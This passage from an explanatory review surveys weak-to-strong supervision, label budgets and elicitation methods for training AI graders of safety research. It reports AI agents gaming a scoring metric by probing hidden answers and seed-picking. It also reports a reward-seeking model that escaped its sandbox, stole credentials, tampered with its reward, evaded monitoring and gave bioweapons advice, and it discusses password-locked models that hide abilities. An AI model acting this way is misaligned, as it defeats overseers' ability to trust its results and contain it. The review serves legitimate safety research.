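| Method | Basis for trusting a label | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Agreement with a consistent true-or-false pattern in the student's internal activity | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | The student's own opinion, combined with an estimate of when the teacher is reliable | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Whether the student's internal activity predicts the label and similar examples share it | 0.75 |
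| MDL curriculum | The teacher's confidence, with the most confident labels used first | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | How much the student's loss on the example falls during training | 0.62 |

The EM posterior method uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the untrained student gives a 90% chance that reply A is better, and the teacher labels B as better. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the odds for A become 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 to 1, and the new label gives A an 86% chance. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1, and A's chance is 32%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from the pattern of labels, trains the student on the new labels, and repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions.

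These methods seem well suited to scattered mistakes but less so to ones that graders share. Overlap density treats a label as reliable when similar examples have the same label. It would keep all 200 designs with a revealing file name, because their labels agree with one another. Epiplexity favors examples that the student can learn from, and a systematic mistake is easy to learn. The EM posterior could correct such a mistake if the student had already learned the correct answer, but not if it had absorbed the same false belief from human writing. A search for a consistent pattern might find the truth, but it might instead find the graders' beliefs, which can be just as consistent.

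The results also varied between tasks. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's initial predictions were less accurate. The researchers also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers found that the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they could have elicited those preferences better, for example by letting the model reason before choosing.

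The score of 0.97 also depended on information that a developer wouldn't have in real use. The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they chose their method using feedback based on the correct answers. The results on mathematics and code are a fairer test, though the researchers still adjusted some settings for the new tasks.

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some learned the hidden answers to the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Others trained many versions of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem. On code, agents ran the programs, or worked out which model had written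 each one and how often that model was right.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The agents exploited the scoring system, much as models trained with RLHF can exploit human graders, even though the researchers had worked hard to make the system resistant to cheating.

### What the newer methods assume

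Several methods published this year try to separate the useful part of weak supervision from the mistakes, and each needs reliable information from another source. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's labels is right. The student then learns only from the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right.

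In chess, about 95% of the labels that the network kept were correct, although the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. A student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% after training on these labels, compared with 38.1% for unfiltered labels and 39.9% for the same number of correct ones. The filtered labels worked better than the correct ones mainly because the filter selected more useful puzzles. The student still solved 43.6% when the researchers replaced the few wrong moves with the official answers. In another family of models, however, the largest student solved only 41.5% with the filter, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

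On general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter student rose from 79.4% to 86.0% with unfiltered weak labels and to 87.1% with filtered ones. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on the filter.

The network has to learn from examples with known answers, though they can come from a different dataset. A network trained on one multiple-choice test worked on others, but was less reliable when the format changed, for instance to chess. A developer would therefore need some correctly graded work in much the same format as safety research. The method also uses the teacher's internal activity, so it suits AI graders, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Even a perfect filter would only remove the 200 designs with the revealing file name. The student would then no longer learn that such designs are sound, but would still not learn that they are flawed.

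A different approach copies what training changed in a small model instead of copying the model's answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning. For each possible next word or step, they calculate

shift = ln *p*(after) − ln *p*(before)

and reward the larger model for steps with a positive shift. Suppose training raises the small model's chance of checking a result from 10% to 30%, and lowers its chance of moving on from 90% to 70%. A student that imitates the small model will check 30% of the time, even if it used to check half the time. The shift is ln 3 = 1.10 for checking and ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for moving on, so a student rewarded with it will check more often than before.

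On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a student that started at 56.7% fell to about 50% when it imitated a small model that scored 51.3%. When Feng and colleagues used the shift instead, the student rose to 63.1%. The transfer took about four hours on eight processors, far less than reinforcement learning on the large model.

The small model in this experiment was weak at mathematics, but its reward came from checking its answers against known ones. Under standard assumptions, the shift is equivalent to the reward that produced it. If people with a shared blind spot had graded the small model, the student would have learned that blind spot from the shift. The method therefore corrects for a teacher's limited ability, but not for mistakes in the grades.

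The shift also becomes unreliable when the student writes text that neither version of the small model would be likely to write. In one comparison, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gave a score of 45.6%, compared with 48.8% for responses of up to 2,000. This may be a problem for safety research, where one project can produce a very long record.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai consider a developer who has several weak supervisors and must decide how much to trust each. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because it also matters which mistakes the student can learn. Comparing the supervisors isn't enough, because their disagreements show only how their mistakes differ. If two panels both give two extra points to every design with a revealing file name, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. The developer therefore needs some correct labels. In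 Li and Cai's linear model, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student's representation is.

### When a model learns to pursue the reward

Flawed rewards can also affect behaviour outside the graded task. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and chooses actions it expects the grader to reward. Such a model resembles a human simulator that uses its predictions to decide what to do. It may seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and so protect another aim. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

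In November 2025, Anthropic researchers linked reward hacking in production training to wider misbehaviour. A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), tested how severe this misbehaviour can become in a large model. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack.

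The same model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader and no way to earn a reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the current task. This is somewhat reassuring, but ordinary tests of behaviour could easily miss the problem. The researchers chose environments they knew to be flawed, so the result shows what heavy exposure to bad rewards can do. Normal training may have a smaller effect. They think the setup plausibly resembles a training run in which the developer makes little effort to prevent cheating.

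In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) try one remedy. They change the training request to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to cheat when nobody asks for it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this in runs where models learned to hack their rewards. Misalignment rose clearly when the hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Models that hacked under inoculation prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never hacked. The study also trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief consistently, even in debate and under hostile questioning, but the belief didn't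 protect it from misalignment. Developers therefore can't judge whether this kind of training works by what the model says it believes.

Inoculation may also work less well than it appears to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment that reappears in particular contexts. Inoculation is also harder to apply to safety research, because a developer can ask for a cheat it knows about but can't describe a mistake that no grader has noticed. The developer could give the model general permission to do whatever earns full marks, but the rewarded research would still contain the mistake. Anthropic also says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

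### Small models' errors and human errors

The experiments with hopeful results mostly used small models as the flawed supervisors, while the study in which RLHF misled people used human judgements or a rule chosen to resemble them. Burns and colleagues warned that a student may copy human errors more easily, because it learns from pretraining what people believe but not specifically how a small model goes wrong. In their own experiments, students improved on their supervisors much less when the supervisors' errors were easy to simulate. Replacing human graders with AI graders wouldn't necessarily help, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes as one another.

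The training also differed. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher labels a fixed set of examples before the student learns from them. In RLHF, the model writes the outputs that the reward model scores, so it can find the kinds of output that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose a grader wrongly approves one unsound design in fifty. In a fixed set with 500 unsound designs, that produces about ten wrong labels. But a model that learns to write designs like those ten can get the grader to approve nearly everything it writes.

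The two differences usually occur together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The agents in Anthropic's April study exploited a scoring program that involved no human judgement, which suggests that a model can also learn to exploit mistakes that aren't human. The evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study were already wrong on over 40% of the passage answers before RLHF, and RLHF increased their error rate.

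Researchers could separate the two effects with programming problems, where a full set of tests shows which programs are correct. A small model and people working under time limits would label the same programs, and the researchers would select an equally accurate set of labels from each. They would then train a copy of the same student model on each set. If the copy trained on human labels improved less on its supervisor than the other copy did, human mistakes would be harder to correct, regardless of the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers could then use each student as a reward model to train another model, and measure how many wrong programs the student accepted during that training.

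## A few accurate labels or many weak ones

A correct label on a hard task usually costs much more than a weak one, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each to buy.

### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to judge whether an experiment design is sound, and has $10,000 to spend on labels. Experts who are always right charge $50 for a yes-or-no verdict, so the money buys 200 verdicts. Graders with less expertise charge $2 and are right 75% of the time, so the same money buys 5,000.

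If half of the designs are sound, a correct verdict carries one bit of information. If the graders' mistakes fall at random, a verdict that is right with probability *p* carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which comes to about 0.19 when *p* is 0.75. The 5,000 weak labels therefore carry about 940 bits and the expert labels only 200. The weak set would stay ahead until the graders' accuracy fell to about 62%.

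The extra information is useful if the model has a lot to learn. Suppose designs come in 1,000 kinds, a verdict on one design holds for its whole kind, and the model knows nothing about them. The expert labels cover at most 200 kinds, and guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 60%. The weak labels provide five votes on each kind, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a model that already has a concept of a sound design only has to learn which of its concepts the developer means. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, and either set of labels contains far more than that.

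The comparison changes if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose one design in four has a file name that reveals the test, and the graders' only mistake is to approve all of these designs. They are still right 75% of the time, but a model that copies them stays at 75% accuracy no matter how many more labels the developer buys.

Expert labels rule this out quickly, because predicting the graders gives the wrong answer on one design in four. The chance that 20 randomly chosen expert labels all agree with the graders is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Those 20 labels cost $1,000, so the developer can discover the problem and still afford 4,500 weak labels.

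### When quantity wins and when quality does

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and tried prices of $0.50, $0.10 and $0.01 for a weak one. These prices are hypothetical, since a correct label on the problems they have in mind would cost far more than $1.

The tasks were yes-or-no versions of seven language datasets, covering subjects such as science, grammar and common sense. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. The student, Llama-3 8B, had only been pretrained. It was trained first on weak labels, then on correct labels for other examples. At each stage, some labels were held back to decide when to stop training, and these counted towards the budget.

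When weak labels cost $0.10 each, the best purchase depended on the budget. Buying only weak labels was best up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $512, and buying only correct labels was best from $1,024. Mallen and Belrose explain this by diminishing returns. Weak labels are right often enough to move the model in the right direction, and a small budget buys many more of them than correct labels. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on correct ones. A developer who can afford enough correct labels for all of training doesn't need weak ones.

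The table shows the best average accuracy on three of the tasks, with the share of labels that were weak in brackets.

| Budget | Weak labels at $0.50 | Weak labels at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 56% (90% weak) | 70% (all weak) |
| $257 | 63% (90% weak) | 77% (90% weak) |
| $1,025 | 80% (none weak) | 82% (30% weak) |
| $4,097 | 87% (none weak) | 87% (none weak) |

When weak labels cost a tenth as much as strong ones, buying 90% weak labels means spending roughly half the money on each kind. With a budget of $1,025, weak labels accounted for only about 4% of the spending in the best mixture.

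Mallen and Belrose always trained on the weak labels first, so their results don't show how much the order matters. There is good reason to expect that it does, because the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments tended to pick up their teacher's mistakes late in training. A student that finished on weak labels might therefore lose some of what it had learned from the correct ones. Finishing on correct labels gives the developer a chance to undo mistakes learned from the weak ones.

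Two cheap additions helped. Putting two example questions with answers into every prompt raised accuracy by up to five points for the same money. Whether those answers were correct made little difference, although the accuracy of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot. The examples probably helped mainly by making the task clearer. The other addition was to buy correct labels only for the questions the student was least certain about after the weak stage. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but the experts have to wait until that stage ends.

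Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, even 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's full ability, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini had already been through post-training and OpenAI's service may include improvements of its own. Still, the trend suggests that developers of the strongest models should favor label quality over quantity, at least when the model already has the ability they want.

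*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies the related question of how to divide a budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for larger models. It finds that results at low budgets can be noisy, and that the ranking of different divisions can change from one budget to the next. A developer who runs a small pilot to choose a mixture of labels could easily have the same problem.

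Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no questions, and they had no benchmark reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. Their weak labels came from a small model. If human mistakes are easier for a student model to copy than a small model's mistakes, correct labels may become the better buy at smaller budgets than the table suggests.

### Easier questions and better-chosen weak labels

Paying more for a label doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that physics PhDs and PhD students can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. A yes-or-no label with random errors at that rate carries only 0.03 bits, so 5,000 such labels would carry less information than 200 correct ones.

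Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones if the same money buys more easy questions or if the easy questions have fewer labeling errors. Easy examples also worked well in their other experiments. A developer could pay experts to label simple experiment designs that they rarely misjudge, but the model would then have to generalize to designs that experts find difficult.

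Another option is to collect many weak labels and use the more reliable ones. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried this on a biology problem, predicting whether reducing one gene's activity in a cell changes another's. They wanted a verifier that scores each step of a model's reasoning, but having biologists label every step would have been far too expensive.

One study generated 351,000 reasoning records and had several automatic judges mark each step. Some judges were language models given different background information. Others used the Math-Shepherd method, which continues the reasoning from a step several times. A majority vote decided each step's label, and two scores estimated how far to trust it.

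The first score is one minus the variance of the votes, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. If five judges agree, the score is 1. If they split four to one, it is 0.84, and if three to two, 0.76. The second score is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps, which must also concern similar genes. The judges can therefore agree on a step but disagree about the steps most similar to it.

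Chan and colleagues chose records so that the four combinations of high and low scores were more evenly represented, since keeping only the labels with high scores would leave mostly easy steps. They then tested which groups of labels to leave out of training. They report that the resulting verifier was competitive even with fewer labelled steps, and that careful selection worked better than training on all the labels.

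The labels were less weak than the name suggests, because every judge had access to the correct final answer. Safety research often has no such answer. Both scores also measure agreement, so they would be high even if every judge missed the same flaw in an experiment design.

During fine-tuning, *REALM* (2026) gives less weight to annotators who seem unreliable, rather than to individual labels. It does this early enough that the model never memorises those annotators' mistakes. Its advantage over ordinary training on the same labels persisted when training ran for five to ten times as long. The experiments used small models, and the method presumably needs some annotators to be better than others.

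### Recovering an ability that a model hides

A few good examples can bring out much of an ability that a model already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew that each model had the hidden ability. They then fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much of that ability came back.

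Some models were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a handful of good demonstrations usually recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations in one subject often recovered ability in others too, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

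Demonstrations from a weaker model helped less. The trained model did better than the model that wrote them, but it often remained well below its full ability, even with more demonstrations. That fits Mallen and Belrose's results. More weak labels bring a model closer to the best performance that weak labels can produce, but going beyond that requires better labels.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations, using only a check on whether each answer was correct. This often worked if the model's visible answers were sometimes good enough to earn a reward, but there was little to reinforce if they were nearly always wrong. Graders who can recognise good research but can't produce it might therefore still elicit it, provided the model occasionally produces some.

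A password is a very simple way to hide an ability, and a model that hid an ability strategically might be harder to unlock. In a small artificial task, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. The researchers also trained their models specifically to do the tasks well, so hidden abilities may be less prominent in ordinary models.

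### Training without outside labels

If the model already has the right concept, it may not need outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their method searches for a set of labels with a high score on

α · *P* − *I*

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

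Suppose the data includes the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. Marking the two claims true and their reverses false produces no contradictions, and each label is easy to predict from the others because they all follow from the same idea of harmlessness. Without the contradiction count, a model could make its labels predictable by calling everything true.

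The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

They compared this with training on correct labels from the benchmark, except for chat replies, where each comparison label came from one human rater.

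| Task (% correct) | Comparison labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better chat reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two bloggers is male | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The last task tested superhuman ability, since people got only 60% of the answers right. The model's own labels brought out nearly as much ability as correct labels did.

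Another experiment shows why counting bits isn't enough. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as the model's own but had random errors. The model did substantially worse with these labels in its prompt than with its own. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels worked better because they matched its understanding of the task. Random errors are the easiest kind to average out, but they can still make it harder for a model to identify the concept behind the labels.

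The method also worked on a much larger model. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of replies using the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so this isn't direct evidence that people would rate them equally.

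Self-labelling can't teach a model an arbitrary preference. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. People would still have to check that the model had interpreted an instruction as they intended.

### Where a model's own labels fail

The concept most natural to a model may not be the one the developer wants. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several methods. In one, which is related to Wen and colleagues' search but needs less compute, the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. Others used linear probes, either without labels or with correct labels from an easy task.

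Researchers added a distraction to mathematics problems by having a character in the prompt agree with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense did much less harm. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

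Most methods also did poorly when the training data contained few or no bad examples. The researchers asked models to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost no method exceeded 0.75. The exception, at 0.87, was a probe on Llama 3.1 70B trained with correct labels for which of two numbers is larger. The same approach scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. This slightly favours accurate labels from another field, since they don't depend on how many bad examples the target data contains.

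The methods were overconfident too. When the data combined mathematics with political value judgements, they were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. A developer who used them on conceptual safety research might get firm answers to questions the model can't settle. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which may do better.

### Ways to combine the labels

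*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to combine a few outside labels with a model's own measure of what fits together. Many rules can fit a small set of labels, so a large model trained on them alone may learn the wrong one. Preferring the rule that is most coherent under the pretrained model narrows the choice. The outside labels can then exclude rules that are coherent but wrong.

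Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by training probes on unlabelled target data together with correct labels from the number task. This helped in some cases but not reliably. A model can't learn from labels about numbers that political leaning is the wrong rule for judging political statements, because a claim about numbers has no political leaning. The developer needs at least some correct labels on cases where the two rules give different answers.

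For safety research, a sensible starting point is to train the model first on weak labels, which cover many kinds of design, and then on expert labels to correct its errors. But using all the expert labels on designs the model is unsure about could be a mistake. If the weak graders always approve designs with a revealing file name, the model will be confident about those designs too, and the experts will never see them. Some expert labels should therefore go to randomly chosen designs.

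The developer can also keep some expert labels out of training and use them to decide, for example, when to stop training on weak labels. In their experiments on general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the answer key to set how many weak labels to keep, but they suggest that a small, correctly labelled sample could do this in practice. With 100 expert labels, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about eight points in either direction. That is precise enough to reveal a blind spot affecting a quarter of all designs, but not to choose between two versions of the student whose accuracy differs by two points.

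Rare flaws are harder to find by random sampling. If the graders miss a flaw that occurs in 2% of designs, a random sample of 100 designs has a 13% chance of including no example of it, and a sample of 20 has a 67% chance. It may be better to pay experts to search for designs that the student wrongly approves, although the results would then be a poor measure of how common such mistakes are.

For some safety research, such as the work discussed in Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, developers can't buy correct labels at any price. The expert labels then have to come from tasks that are easier to check, so even a mixture of strong and weak supervision depends on the model's skill transferring from those tasks to the research.
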